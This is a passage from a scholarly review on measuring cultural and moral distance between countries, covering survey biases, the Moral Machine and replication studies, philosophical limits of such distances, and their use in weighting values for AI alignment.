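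Kusano, Napier and Jost (2025), in *The Mismeasure of Culture*, go further and argue that invariance is rarely an appropriate requirement for comparing societies. They point out that the standards grew out of concern for fairness when institutions select individuals by test scores, and that the assumptions behind them usually don't apply to societies. They would instead separate cultural differences in scores from bias due to the method. Sterner and Goretzko (2026), in *The mismeasure of comparability*, also want to stop requiring invariance before countries can be compared, but have doubts about correlating country scores with outside indices.

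Setting aggregation weights is much more like selecting candidates than like ordinary research on societies, because a mistaken score takes influence away from a particular country. Fairness therefore matters more, and an error that would be tolerable in a correlation across 60 countries is harder to excuse when setting weights.

A recent study gives an idea of how large such errors are. In *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, Yang and Ma (2026) reanalysed answers from 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions about how much they trust scientists. The scale passed the configural and metric levels but failed the scalar one. They then used alignment, a method that estimates national averages while allowing some loadings and intercepts to differ, but alignment worked for only two of the scale's four parts. The new ranking correlated with the original at 0.97, but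 62 of the 68 places changed position, one of them by 15 ranks. Most of these changes came from dropping two parts of the scale. When the rankings before and after alignment used the same two parts, 36 places moved, typically by one rank.

Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *What Societies Are Polarized About*, combined surveys of 2.13 million people in 155 countries to measure how divided each country is on five political dimensions. Dropping questions wherever they failed a comparability check hardly changed the rankings of countries by internal division, with correlations of at least 0.997. Comparability was weakest for commitment to democracy and economic left–right, mainly between Africa and other regions. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore read those comparisons "as orderings rather than distances". Weights based on cultural distance need more than an ordering, and African countries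 are among those that such weights might be meant to help.

The choice of survey mattered far more in their data. When two survey programmes covered the same country, the two profiles of what divides its people correlated at 0.17, while profiles from two waves of the same programme correlated at 0.49.

### Response styles and translation

A habit of choosing the ends of a scale can distort country averages. Sokolov illustrates this with two imaginary countries where nearly everyone has the same favourable view of something. On a four-point scale, both averages should be about 3.5. If people in one country prefer "strongly agree" and people in the other prefer "agree", the averages move towards 4 and 3, creating a false gap of up to a third of the scale's range. CFST mostly avoids this error by merging the two answers. Sokolov notes that average differences in response style between countries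 are often small in practice.

Merging doesn't correct for a habit of agreeing with whatever the interviewer reads out. The equality questions ask people whether they agree with statements such as "men make better political leaders than women." A respondent who agrees with everything out of politeness looks like an opponent of equality, and a country with many such respondents looks further from Sweden than it is.

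Random answers usually shrink the measured distance between countries. If 20 percent of people in one country and 80 percent in another accept divorce, the fixation index is 0.36. If a fifth of the respondents in both countries answer at random, the recorded shares become 26 and 74 percent and the index drops to 0.23. Welzel and Inglehart find that answers are more consistent in technologically advanced societies. Sokolov takes this to mean that estimates for less advanced societies are less certain and more likely to be biased. Random error would reduce the weight these societies receive for their cultural distance, while systematic error could raise or lower it.

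A translation error changes a country's distance from every other country, in a direction that depends on the mistake. The size of the effect depends on the measure. A false index of 0.36 on one question adds less than 0.004 to a CFST averaged over 100 questions. On the cultural map, the same question might be one of ten indicators, and in a classifier it could dominate the result. A developer who limits the measure to a few moral questions, to exclude questions about television, also gives each bad translation more influence.

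### Fear of answering freely

*Measuring the Machine* (2026), which uses the World Values Survey to evaluate language models, lists face-to-face interviews among the survey's strengths. These interviews reach people without an internet connection, but respondents may be less willing to admit an unpopular or illegal opinion to a stranger in person.

Suppose 30 percent of people in a country accept homosexuality, but half of them hide this view from the interviewer, so the survey records 15 percent. Everyone in the two comparison countries answers honestly.

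| Comparison country | Index with honest answers | Index as measured |
|---|---|---|
| 80% accept homosexuality | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 10% accept homosexuality | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Fear makes the country look further from permissive countries and closer to strict ones. If most of the other countries are permissive, distance weighting would then give it more influence, and that influence would support views that some of its people only pretended to hold. Under a redundancy discount, it might instead lose weight because it looks nearly identical to the strict country. Fear can also make a distinctive country look ordinary, if people protect themselves by choosing answers in the middle of the scale.

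### Countries and groups left out

*The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) scores how closely the make-up of a survey's sample matches the world's population. On its main measure, the World Values Survey averages 0.195 over seven waves, although a typical wave has about 57,600 respondents. Global Dialogues has only about 1,075 people in each survey but scores 0.342, because it recruits from about 59 countries, compared with an average of about 40 for the World Values Survey.

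The survey can miss groups within a country, such as prisoners and speakers of small minority languages. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) says that the survey represents a country's mainstream views, not all of its views. The effect on a national distance may be slight. If a missing minority is 5 percent of the population, and 90 percent of its members accept divorce compared with 30 percent of everyone else, the survey would report 30 percent instead of 33. But the minority's views would have no influence, however the developer weights the country.

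Missing countries also change the weights of those that remain. Imagine two regions of eight countries each, where countries are 0.05 apart within a region and 0.25 apart across regions. With full coverage, every country has the same average distance from the others. If the survey reaches only two countries in the second region, each of those two has an average distance of 0.23 from the other surveyed countries, against 0.09 for each country in the first region. Under weights proportional to average distance, the second region would get 38 percent of the total, compared with 50 percent under full coverage and 20 percent under equal country weights. Distance weighting partly makes up for the missing countries in this example, but the extra weight goes to the two surveyed countries, and their six neighbours may not share their views as closely as the example assumes.

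## Experiments and field behaviour as tests of moral distance

Translation errors, politeness and fear can all distort what people tell an interviewer. Researchers can check a distance computed from those answers against evidence from outside the survey. If two countries are far apart on this measure, their people should also judge moral dilemmas and treat strangers differently. As Meuleman and colleagues argued, such a link would not prove that the survey answers are comparable. But a distance that predicted neither judgement nor conduct would be a poor basis for weighting moral views.

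### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website, launched in June 2016, where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. In one dilemma, the car kills two elderly men and an elderly woman if it stays on course, but if it swerves, it kills its passengers, who are a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors see 13 dilemmas per session and click on the outcome they prefer. The dilemmas vary nine factors: the characters' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, whether the car has to swerve to spare them, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

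For each factor, the researchers computed how much more often people spared one side than the other. If three-quarters of the choices between young and old characters spare the young, the score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The actual worldwide score for age was 0.49, making it one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. People had only a slight preference for the car staying on course over swerving, with a score of 0.06.

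Countries differ in how strong these preferences are, but rarely in their direction. Across the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, scores range from roughly 0.4 to 0.6 for age and roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for species. People in nearly all countries also preferred to spare women. Among the almost half a million respondents who answered questions about themselves, men and women, rich and poor, and religious and non-religious people also leaned the same way on every factor.

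This agreement may be partly due to the format. The age dilemmas always set younger characters against older ones, so somebody who thinks a car should ignore age can't say so directly and can only follow some other rule, such as always staying on course. A German ethics commission also took the view in 2017 that cars should make no distinction by age. The strong preference for the young therefore doesn't show that most people would want it written into a standard.

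Studies of the older trolley dilemmas, which ask whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save several, found a similar mix of agreement and difference. For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected 70,000 responses to three such dilemmas. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* reports that people in all 42 countries ranked the three in the same order of acceptability, but that those in Eastern countries found sacrifice less acceptable overall than those in Western ones. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes another study, in which people in all 45 countries were more willing to sacrifice someone by diverting a trolley with a switch than by pushing a person off a footbridge. A distance based on how people ranked the three dilemmas would be zero between any two of the 42 countries, even where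 their levels of acceptance differed.

### Distance from the United States in the dilemmas

To group countries by their answers in the Moral Machine, the researchers rescaled the nine scores so that each had the same spread across countries, then used a clustering algorithm. It produced three large clusters:

- Western: North America and much of Europe.
- Eastern: countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
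- Southern: Latin America, France and several places with French influence.

The preference for the young is weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also has a stronger preference for women and fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets.

Rescaling has the same drawback here as in the Kogut–Singh index. Countries' scores for staying on course range only from about 0 to 0.09, but rescaling makes differences on that factor count as much as differences on sparing humans over pets, where the range is several times as wide.

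Awad and colleagues also computed each country's distance from the United States across the nine rescaled scores and compared it with the cultural fixation index (CFST). The rank correlation was 0.49, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the countries identically. In a regression on 65 countries, CFST and geographic distance together explained 18 percent of the variation in distance on the Moral Machine. So cultural distance predicts differences in these judgements, but most of the variation has other sources.

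Some countries rank very differently on the two measures. Egypt is the furthest country from the United States on CFST but about halfway down the list on the Moral Machine, next to Uruguay and France. Japan is about halfway down on CFST and among the furthest on the Moral Machine. Vietnam is one of the furthest on CFST, but on the Moral Machine it is closer to the United States than Norway is.

Chance could explain part of this for countries with few respondents. By a rough calculation, 100 respondents make about 260 choices between young and old characters. This gives a country's score a standard error of about 0.05, when scores vary by only about 0.2 between countries. Japan probably had far more than 100 respondents, in which case chance can't explain its position in the same way.

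Genetic distance from the United States had a higher rank correlation with distance on the Moral Machine (0.58), although it covered more countries. In the regression that also included geographic distance, it did worse than CFST, with only 6 percent of the variation explained. Genetic distance isn't calculated from moral views, so if it can come close to CFST or beat it, the correlation of 0.49 is weak evidence that CFST captures specifically moral differences. Both measures may only reflect broad differences between world regions.

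### Who answered, and how much each country counted

Visitors to the Moral Machine, an online game about car crashes, chose to take part. About 70 percent were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. The researchers reweighted the American answers to match the US population by age, sex, income and education, which changed little except the preference for sparing pedestrians. They didn't do this for the other 129 countries. Reweighting also assumes that people who chose to play think like demographically similar people who didn't.

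The bias could understate or overstate the differences between countries. Young graduates interested in technology may be more alike across countries than their compatriots are, in which case the real differences are larger than those on the website. But the website may also attract a narrower group in countries where fewer people use the internet, which would create differences that don't exist between the populations.

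The worldwide scores count every decision equally, so countries with many visitors, such as the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France, influence them most. Awad and colleagues considered weighting countries equally, which would give Luxembourg as much weight as a populous country, and weighting them by population, which would favour countries such as China and India. They called all three options "both justifiable and open to criticism" and kept the original weights, treating their respondents as representative of the people most interested in self-driving cars.

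### Wallets, blood and parking tickets

What people do may be better evidence than what they choose in a game. Muthukrishna and colleagues compared CFST with three kinds of behaviour that other researchers had recorded:

- how often people returned dropped wallets, with or without money in them
- how many voluntary, unpaid blood donations a country has per 1,000 people
- how many parking tickets United Nations diplomats left unpaid in New York, where immunity protected them from penalties (the averages ran from 0 to 249 per diplomat)

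The table gives the correlation between CFST from each reference country and the gap in behaviour. An asterisk marks correlations unlikely to be due to chance. The parking ticket data have no American figure, so that entry uses each country's number of tickets instead of a gap.

| Behaviour | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Returning a wallet with money | 0.51* | 0.23 |
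| Returning a wallet without money | 0.45* | 0.32 |
| Donating blood | 0.51* | −0.29* |
| Leaving parking tickets unpaid | 0.40* | 0.16 |

People in countries culturally further from the United States returned fewer wallets and gave less blood, and their diplomats ignored more parking tickets. Distance from China has no reliable correlation with wallet returns or ignored tickets. Countries further from China on CFST tend to have blood donation rates more similar to China's, the opposite of the expected pattern.

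Muthukrishna and colleagues offer the same two explanations here as for psychological traits. WEIRD societies may really be unusual, or researchers may have studied what looks unusual from a Western point of view. Hofstede's long-term orientation supports the second explanation. China is the outlier on this trait, and the gap between a country's score and China's correlates at 0.53 with CFST from China. The equivalent correlation for the United States is −0.06. If more research had started from traits like this one, distance from China might look like the better predictor.

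The choice of behaviours fits the second explanation too. Returning a stranger's wallet, giving blood anonymously and paying a fine that nobody can enforce are all ways of treating strangers and institutions well, and none of them measures what people do for their relatives. A researcher who recorded how much adults spend on their ageing parents might find a different pattern, and few people would consider supporting one's parents less moral than paying a parking ticket.

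A correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variation between countries, and the estimate is uncertain when there are few countries. The wallet data cover 33 countries, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation for wallets with money runs from 0.18 to 0.73. The correlations are also not adjusted for income or for how well institutions work. For example, a country without enough blood banks will collect little blood even if its people are generous.

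Even at face value, these correlations support only a narrow use of CFST. If the United States is near one end of a scale of behaviour towards strangers, a country's distance from it roughly indicates that country's position on the scale. Weights based on average distance also depend on the distances between other pairs, such as Sweden and Colombia, and these correlations don't test whether those distances predict anything.

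### The Many Labs 2 replications

Cultural distance can also fail to predict a difference because a study is too small or covers too few cultures. In 2018 the Many Labs 2 project published the results of repeating 28 psychology studies with 15,305 people in 36 countries. Its researchers found that only 3 of the 28 effects differed significantly between WEIRD and less WEIRD samples. About 50 later articles cite the project when discussing cultural differences.

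The 2024 reanalysis, *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, argues that the project had little chance of finding cultural effects. Americans made up 39 percent of the participants, and researchers recruited people everywhere through universities or an online labour market. On average, the samples' countries were only 0.055 from the United States on CFST, closer than Germany (0.069 in the updated data). The division into two groups was also crude, since it put Chile with Germany and Sweden but Uruguay in the other group. Two of the reanalysis's authors also worked on the CFST distances between countries.

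To find out what such a design could detect, the researchers simulated it. They assumed that an effect has size *d*<sub>USA</sub> in the United States and shrinks as cultural distance grows:

$$d_i = d_{USA}\left(1 - k\,\frac{CF_{ST,i}}{CF_{ST,max}}\right)$$

Here *k* is the strength of cultural influence. At *k* = 0 the effect is the same everywhere, at *k* = 0.5 it is half as large in the most distant country, and at *k* = 1 it disappears there. The effect in the United States was set at 0.35 standard deviations, which is typical for social psychology, and the 60 samples came from the same mix of countries as the real project.

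The comparison of WEIRD and less WEIRD samples found a significant difference only 28 percent of the time with *k* = 1, and 4 percent of the time with *k* = 0.5. The narrow range of countries helps explain this, because an effect that disappears at a distance of 0.3 still has about four-fifths of its size in the United States at 0.055.

The actual project found differences in 11 percent of its effects, between the results for *k* = 0.5 and *k* = 1. According to the article, this suggests that culture has at least a moderate influence. That may be right, but culture is the only source of differences between samples in the simulation, while real laboratories also differ in how they run a study and whom they recruit. By one standard test, 39 percent of the real effects varied significantly between samples, compared with 6 percent in the simulation even at *k* = 1, so something besides the simulated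 cultural influence probably contributed to the variation.

The researchers then reanalysed the real data with CFST in place of the two groups. The number of significant effects rose from three to four, and two of the four concern moral judgement. One is about whether people regard a harmful side effect as intentional, and the other is about a dilemma in which saving several people results in one death. The researchers also tried the distances between participants' countries, not only distance from the United States, and found no consistently significant effect. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing the distances that a weighting rule would use. The result is disappointing for such a rule, but the test was too weak to be strong evidence against it. The researchers reported that the reanalysis didn't substantially change the original conclusions.

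A country can also poorly represent the people sampled in it. About 16 percent of the participants were born elsewhere, and in the United Arab Emirates the figure reached 61 percent. In an exploratory analysis of the American samples, being born abroad made a significant difference in 12 of 23 studies.

### Moral foundations and offensive language

Moral foundations theory holds that people everywhere base moral judgements on a few innate concerns, whose importance varies between individuals and cultures. The revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire, published in 2023, uses 36 statements to measure six of them: care, equality, proportionality (whether people get what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. It comes closer to measuring moral priorities than a general survey does, and it separates equality from proportionality, both of which people might call fairness. *The immorality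 of too much money*, which covers 20 nations, predicts that people who stress equality will be more likely to condemn excessive wealth, and people who stress proportionality less likely.

In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) used the revised questionnaire to study why people disagree about offensive language. They recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions. Each person rated 40 social media comments, including five quality checks, on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". The comments were in English and participants had to read and write it well, so the study left out many people who might have differed more.

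Average ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average was 1.19 in the Arab region and 0.80 in both Oceania and the region that includes China and Japan. Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language. The differences between regions were smaller in that half but did not disappear, so they do not come only from different understandings of the word "offensive".

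The regions also differed on all six moral foundations, and differences in care and purity explained part of the gap in ratings. Someone who scored one point higher on care than their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The estimated effect of the country's own average was larger, at 0.27, but it was not statistically significant, and 21 countries are too few to estimate it precisely.

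CFST did not reliably predict the ratings. Countries more similar to the United States tended to give lower ratings, but the relationship was not significant (*p* = 0.18). It became significant when Davani and colleagues left out China, whose participants gave unusually low ratings and were unusually likely to be between 30 and 50 years old. A result that depends on excluding one country out of 21 is fragile, even though there may be good reasons to distrust the Chinese sample. The trend is also hard to reconcile with Hofstede's dimensions, because people in more individualist countries gave higher ratings and the United States has the highest individualism score of all.

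### How clear differences can be a small share of the variation

Davani and colleagues also estimated that differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 percent of the variation in ratings, differences between countries for 2.9 percent and differences between regions for 0.7 percent. The rest presumably comes from differences between the comments and from variation the model does not explain.

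This is compatible with significant differences between 25 of 28 pairs of regions. Significance depends on how precisely a study measures an average, which improves with more people. The share of variation depends on how large the gap between averages is compared with the spread of individual answers, and recruiting more people doesn't change that.

The Arab region and the region that includes China make a good example, because they are at opposite ends of the averages:

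1. The gap between their averages is 1.19 − 0.80 = 0.39.
2. With at least 450 people per region, each average has a standard error of roughly 0.04, and the gap has one of roughly 0.06. The gap is more than six times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.
3. Individual ratings have standard deviations of 1.48 and 1.22, which gives an average variance within the regions of about 1.84.
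4. If the regions count equally, each average is 0.195 from their midpoint, so the variance between them is 0.195², or about 0.04.
5. The share between regions is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 1.84), or about 2 percent.

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating from the Arab region would be higher than one from the other region only about 58 percent of the time. Knowing where somebody lives is therefore very little help in guessing how they will rate a comment.

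A small share can still matter in practice. Suppose a platform removes comments above some level of offensiveness, and 5 percent of ratings in one region exceed that level. If ratings in another region are higher by the same fraction of a standard deviation as in the example, about 9 percent would exceed it there.

Only part of the 39.5 percent is moral disagreement. Some people habitually choose high numbers, and the model counts that habit as a difference between individuals. But care and purity scores predict ratings among people in the same country, so some of the variation is about values. A weight attached to a country can't reflect these individual differences. Doubling Egypt's weight, for example, doubles the influence of Egyptians who find a comment harmless along with those who find it disgusting.

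The share of variation that lies between countries is much larger for some moral questions. In the survey data from 2010–2014, Swedes rated the justifiability of abortion 8.0 on average and Pakistanis rated it 1.5, on a scale from 1 to 10. With those averages, the variance within each country can't exceed 14 for Sweden or 4.25 for Pakistan. The variance between the two countries is 3.25², or about 10.6, so more than half of the total variation must lie between them, however much people disagree within each country. A developer who computed this share for each question could see where a country's weight would shift influence between different moral views, and where it would mostly give more weight to a disagreement that every country already has.

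## Philosophical analysis of what a distance can register

Swedes and Pakistanis give very different answers to the survey's question on abortion, but the answers don't show why. People in the two countries might hold different moral principles. Or they might share a principle but have different beliefs about pregnancy, or live in conditions where that principle leads to different conclusions. Philosophers and social scientists have long argued over how to tell these cases apart.

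### Fundamental and derivative disagreement

A moral disagreement is derivative if it results from differences in factual beliefs, in circumstances or in what people take an act to mean, and fundamental if it would remain without these differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of the death penalty, which people may disagree about only because they hold different beliefs about its effects. Disagreement about polygamy could also be derivative, since societies that accept it and those that reject it may be applying the same basic principles to different conditions.

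The psychologist Solomon Asch argued in 1952 that much apparent moral variation between cultures came from differences in factual belief. In one of his examples, people believed that the dead forever keep the health they had when they died, so they killed their ageing parents while the parents were still vigorous, as a way of caring for them. A survey question about killing one's parents would place this society far from nearly every other, even though it shares the principle that children should look after their parents.

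Because anthropologists' reports seldom showed whether a moral disagreement stemmed from different factual beliefs, the philosopher Richard Brandt studied the Hopi of the American Southwest in person. Doris and Stich (2012) recount his best-known finding in *As a Matter of Fact*. Hopi children tied birds to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long, and an informant said that nobody objected. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain why white Americans felt differently, such as a belief that animals feel no pain or that an afterlife would reward the birds, but found none. He concluded that the two groups had a "basic difference of attitude", but warned that fieldwork leaves much uncertain.

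Michele Moody-Adams, in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), doubts that an observer could establish this. The observer would have to show that both sides understand the act in the same way, and that the informants speak for their culture even though its members may disagree. Feleppa's *Review of Familiar Places* (2000) describes the book as a defence of moral objectivity, so Moody-Adams has a stake in the answer, but the difficulty remains even for readers who reject that view.

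Doris, Stich and Alexandra Plakias argue that some disagreements are probably fundamental, citing research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on honour in the American South. In one experiment, employers across the United States received a letter from a fictional job applicant with a criminal conviction. In one version, the applicant had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. In the other, he had stolen cars when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies, those from southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than those from northern employers, but sympathy for the thief did not differ by region.

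Doris and Stich think this difference would persist under the conditions Brandt thought moral judgement required: impartiality, full knowledge of the facts and a normal state of mind. Southerners seem willing to apply the same rule to strangers, both sides would agree about what happened in the bar, and there is no evidence that either side is irrational.

They call their conclusion tentative, and there are reasons for caution. The word "insult" both describes an act and condemns it, so it is hard to separate disagreement about the facts from disagreement about values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers also count a lack of systematic reflection as a defect, and the experiments don't show that the difference would persist after such reflection.

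The philosophers' main candidate for a fundamental disagreement, over how to respond to an insult, comes from a country whose regions hardly differ on the cultural fixation index (CFST). The average distance between regions is only 0.01. Because that average covers all pairs of regions and a wide range of questions, a sharp difference over insults could easily go unnoticed.

### Why people might reject divorce

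Suppose 70 percent of people in country A say that divorce can be justified, but only 30 percent in country B. The fixation index for this question is 0.16. The table gives three possible explanations.

| Why more people in B reject divorce | What might close the gap | Index |
|---|---|---|
| They rank family unity above personal freedom | A change in priorities | 0.16 |
| They believe divorce does children more harm than people in A believe | Better evidence about children | 0.16 |
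| Divorce leaves more children in poverty in B | Support for single parents | 0.16 |

The index is the same in every row because CFST uses only the share of people who give each answer. The cultural map, which includes abortion but not divorce, has the same limitation, because two countries with the same averages have the same position, whatever reasons their people have for their answers.

There is evidence that priorities matter. *Cultural and Personal Values Interact to Predict Divorce*, which covers more than 100,000 people in over 55 countries, found that people consider divorce more justifiable in nations that emphasise autonomy than in nations that emphasise embeddedness in a group and its traditions.

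Consequences seem to matter too. *European views of divorce among parents of young children* (Rijken and Liefbroer, 2012) used answers from 37,975 people in 22 countries about divorce by parents of children under 12. Disapproval was stronger in countries where more single parents were poor and weaker where more children attended formal child care. Both patterns remained after the researchers accounted for divorce rates and secularisation. Poverty was most strongly related to the attitudes of mothers, who usually look after the children after a divorce. Causation could also run the other way, since governments may support single parents more generously where the public already accepts divorce.

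Respondents may also be thinking of different kinds of divorce. Rijken and Liefbroer cite figures for the Netherlands in 2000, when 9 percent of people disapproved of divorce by a childless couple and 44 percent disapproved if the couple had young children. The World Values Survey's item on divorce doesn't mention children. If people in one country thought of childless couples and people in another thought of couples with young children, the index could again be about 0.16, even if the two countries' views were identical.

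The reason for the gap matters to anyone building a consensus value system. If B's people object only because divorce makes children poor, both countries might accept a rule that parents may divorce when their children will be provided for. An AI system that followed this rule could give different advice in A and B without favouring either country's values. Averaging the two countries' answers would produce an intermediate view of divorce that suits neither. If the gap comes from factual beliefs, the system can present the evidence. Only a difference in priorities requires the developer to choose between the two value systems or balance them.

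Some philosophers wouldn't call even that difference fundamental, because both sides care about family and freedom. C. D. Meyers explained moral disagreements this way in 2013, and *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a dissertation from the University of Notre Dame, criticises the explanation. The dispute matters less for combining value systems, since priorities are part of a value system by definition.

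### Sorting the questions by moral content

The Association for Psychological Science's *Cultural and Psychological Distance* describes an online tool that calculates CFST for chosen groups of questions. The tool offers nine dimensions on politics but only three on law and two on sexuality.

For weighting moral views, it helps to sort the questions into five kinds:

- Moral judgements ask whether an act is acceptable or what people owe each other. Some are outside the survey's block on ethics, such as whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce.
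- Questions on religious practice, such as how often someone attends services, are indirect evidence of values. Attendance also depends on what a religion requires and what a government permits.
- Questions on trust mostly measure what people expect of others. A person who distrusts strangers may still think everyone should be honest.
- Political priorities mix values with circumstances. Someone may put fighting inflation ahead of free speech because prices have just doubled.
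- Life satisfaction has no moral content by itself, though people's values may affect how satisfied they are.

The number of questions of each kind can determine which countries count as close. The next table compares country A with B and C on an invented questionnaire of 100 questions.

| Kind of question | Number | Average index, A and B | Average index, A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgements | 15 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
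| Religious practice | 15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Trust | 25 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Political priorities | 40 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Life satisfaction | 5 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| All questions counted equally | 100 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| All five kinds counted equally | | 0.11 | 0.08 |

A disagrees sharply with B about right and wrong, but hardly at all with C. Yet C is slightly further from A than B is if every question counts equally. Counting the five kinds of question equally puts B further away, and using only moral judgements makes B twenty times as far from A as C is.

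In real surveys, how much countries differ also depends on the topic. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, compared 86,272 people in 60 countries on 22 measures of values, trust, morality and politics. They calculated how much the distributions of answers in two countries overlap, treating each distribution as a bell curve. The average overlap was 84 percent, but on personal and sexual morality some overlaps were as low as 6 percent, with Pakistan at one extreme and the Netherlands and Sweden at the other. The lowest overlap for trust in science was 42 percent, between India and Libya, though people in both countries tended to trust science.

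Liew and colleagues trained a classifier to tell countries apart, and it relied mostly on questions about petitions and religion, and less on moral judgements. The acceptability of homosexuality was the most useful question in only 6.8 percent of comparisons with the United States.

Keeping only the moral items would remove petitions and television from the distance, but the remaining items would still cover only some moral topics. Hanel and colleagues divide the survey's 15 items on debatable acts into seven on personal and sexual matters, five on dishonesty and three on violence. A distance based on them would largely reflect disagreement about the first group, which has nearly half the items and the largest differences between countries. The items also mostly cover what people may do, not what they ought to do for the poor or for ageing parents. A country whose people feel an unusually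 strong duty to relatives could therefore appear typical.

### What a single number omits

Even if every question were about morality, a single distance would leave out much of what a developer needs to know:

- Direction. The index is 0.16 whether A or B is the more permissive country. The classifier's ranking of useful questions has the same gap, and Liew and colleagues had to plot the answers separately to learn that Japanese respondents put more emphasis on doing good for society and Americans on having a good time.
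- Intensity. CFST loses some of it by merging graded answers, but even a ten-point rating of how justifiable divorce is doesn't measure how much someone minds when other people divorce.
- Reasons. Toth and Kemmelmeier (2009), in *Divorce Attitudes Around the World*, distinguished attitudes to divorce by whether people considered the consequences for children. Individualist societies were more favourable to divorce than collectivist ones, but the most individualist and the most collectivist societies were similar in which type of attitude prevailed.
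- Acceptable compromises. Opponents and supporters of divorce might both accept a waiting period, or a guarantee of support for the children. Surveys that ask only for people's own view don't reveal which second-best rule they could live with.
- What people would endorse on reflection. Doris and Stich describe an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most participants preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 to a gamble with the same expected result. When the researchers described the certain outcome as 400 deaths, most preferred the gamble. People who change their answer with the wording probably haven't settled on a considered view.

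Researchers could fill some of these gaps with follow-up questions. They could ask opponents of divorce whether they would still object if the children were sure to be well provided for, and ask supporters whether evidence of harm would change their minds. The answers would at least roughly distinguish between the explanations in the divorce example, but people are not always good at predicting how they would react to facts they don't yet believe.

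### Shared practices as values

A defender of these measures could object to this search for principles behind the answers, on the grounds that shared answers and practices are part of what a culture values and an outsider should not discount them just because they have a factual or economic explanation. Muthukrishna and colleagues make a similar point. They acknowledge that survey answers reflect genes and personal experience as well as culture, but add that these expressed differences are arguably what interests researchers.

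The honour culture of the American South supports this reply. Nisbett and Cohen trace it to herders, who needed a reputation for violence because their animals were easy to steal. Herding has almost disappeared from the region, but parents still pass the honour code on to their children. An attitude that began as a response to circumstances has become something people value even though those circumstances have gone.

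Removing religious questions from a measure of moral distance isn't neutral. A devout Muslim may regard daily prayer as a duty as binding as honesty, and may well reject a researcher's decision to classify prayer as practice and honesty as morality.

But the reply doesn't cover every shared answer. If parents in B oppose divorce because it would leave their children hungry, they might be glad to live somewhere without that risk, where they could think differently about divorce. Their opposition is a sincere judgement about their situation, but not a way of life they want to preserve. The test is whether people would keep the practice if the conditions behind it changed, and the survey has no question about that.

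### Whether a nation has a value system

Lera-Leri and colleagues allow a country to have a value system, which includes priorities among values. A national distribution of answers states how many people gave each answer. It need not yield any set of priorities, even if every citizen has a clear one. Suppose a country consists of three equally large groups:

- One ranks freedom first, security second and tradition third.
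- Another ranks security first, tradition second and freedom third.
- The remaining group ranks tradition first, freedom second and security third.

Two-thirds of the people put freedom above security, two-thirds put security above tradition, and two-thirds put tradition above freedom. No ranking agrees with all three majorities, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Averaging the ranks gives a three-way tie, which nobody in the population believes. The "national value system" would then be a product of the rule used to combine the rankings.

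Some evidence supports treating countries as more than collections of people. Hanel and colleagues found that two countries overlap less on average (84 percent) than two religious denominations (about 90 percent) or two groups that differ in income, education, age or sex (96 to 97 percent). The classifier's high accuracy also suggests that there are national patterns, although not mainly moral ones. Laws and schools can also make values collective, which separate opinions are not. Doris and Stich argue that permissive laws on guns and self-defence both reflect and reinforce southern honour culture, but both the culture and the laws in their example are regional rather than national.

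Moral differences can also follow class. Doris and Stich describe a study in which Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities about acts that were offensive but harmed nobody. Poorer and less educated participants were more likely to want the person responsible stopped or punished, and less likely to think the act would be fine in a country where it was customary.

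A national distribution therefore summarizes many people's answers. It helps predict what people in a country are likely to say, but a developer can't assume that anyone holds the combination of views it describes. To find value systems that people do hold, the developer would have to group individuals by the similarity of their whole patterns of answers, even if some groups cross borders. On whether a young woman may choose her own husband, some Pakistanis would probably be in the same group as most Swedes.

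## Studies of whose values language models reflect

AI researchers use cultural distance mainly to find out whose values a language model's answers resemble. They ask the model survey questions, compare its answers with those of people in each country, and check whether agreement is lower for countries culturally further from the United States. A few researchers have also tried to change models, and some of their methods use distance to weight preferences or cultures.

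### Distance from the United States as a yardstick

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) objected that technical reports often compare language models with "human" performance without saying which humans they mean. They found that the models' performance on cognitive tasks most resembled that of people from WEIRD societies, and that the resemblance fell sharply with cultural distance from those societies (r = −0.70). Cultural distance therefore accounted for about half of the variation in resemblance across populations.

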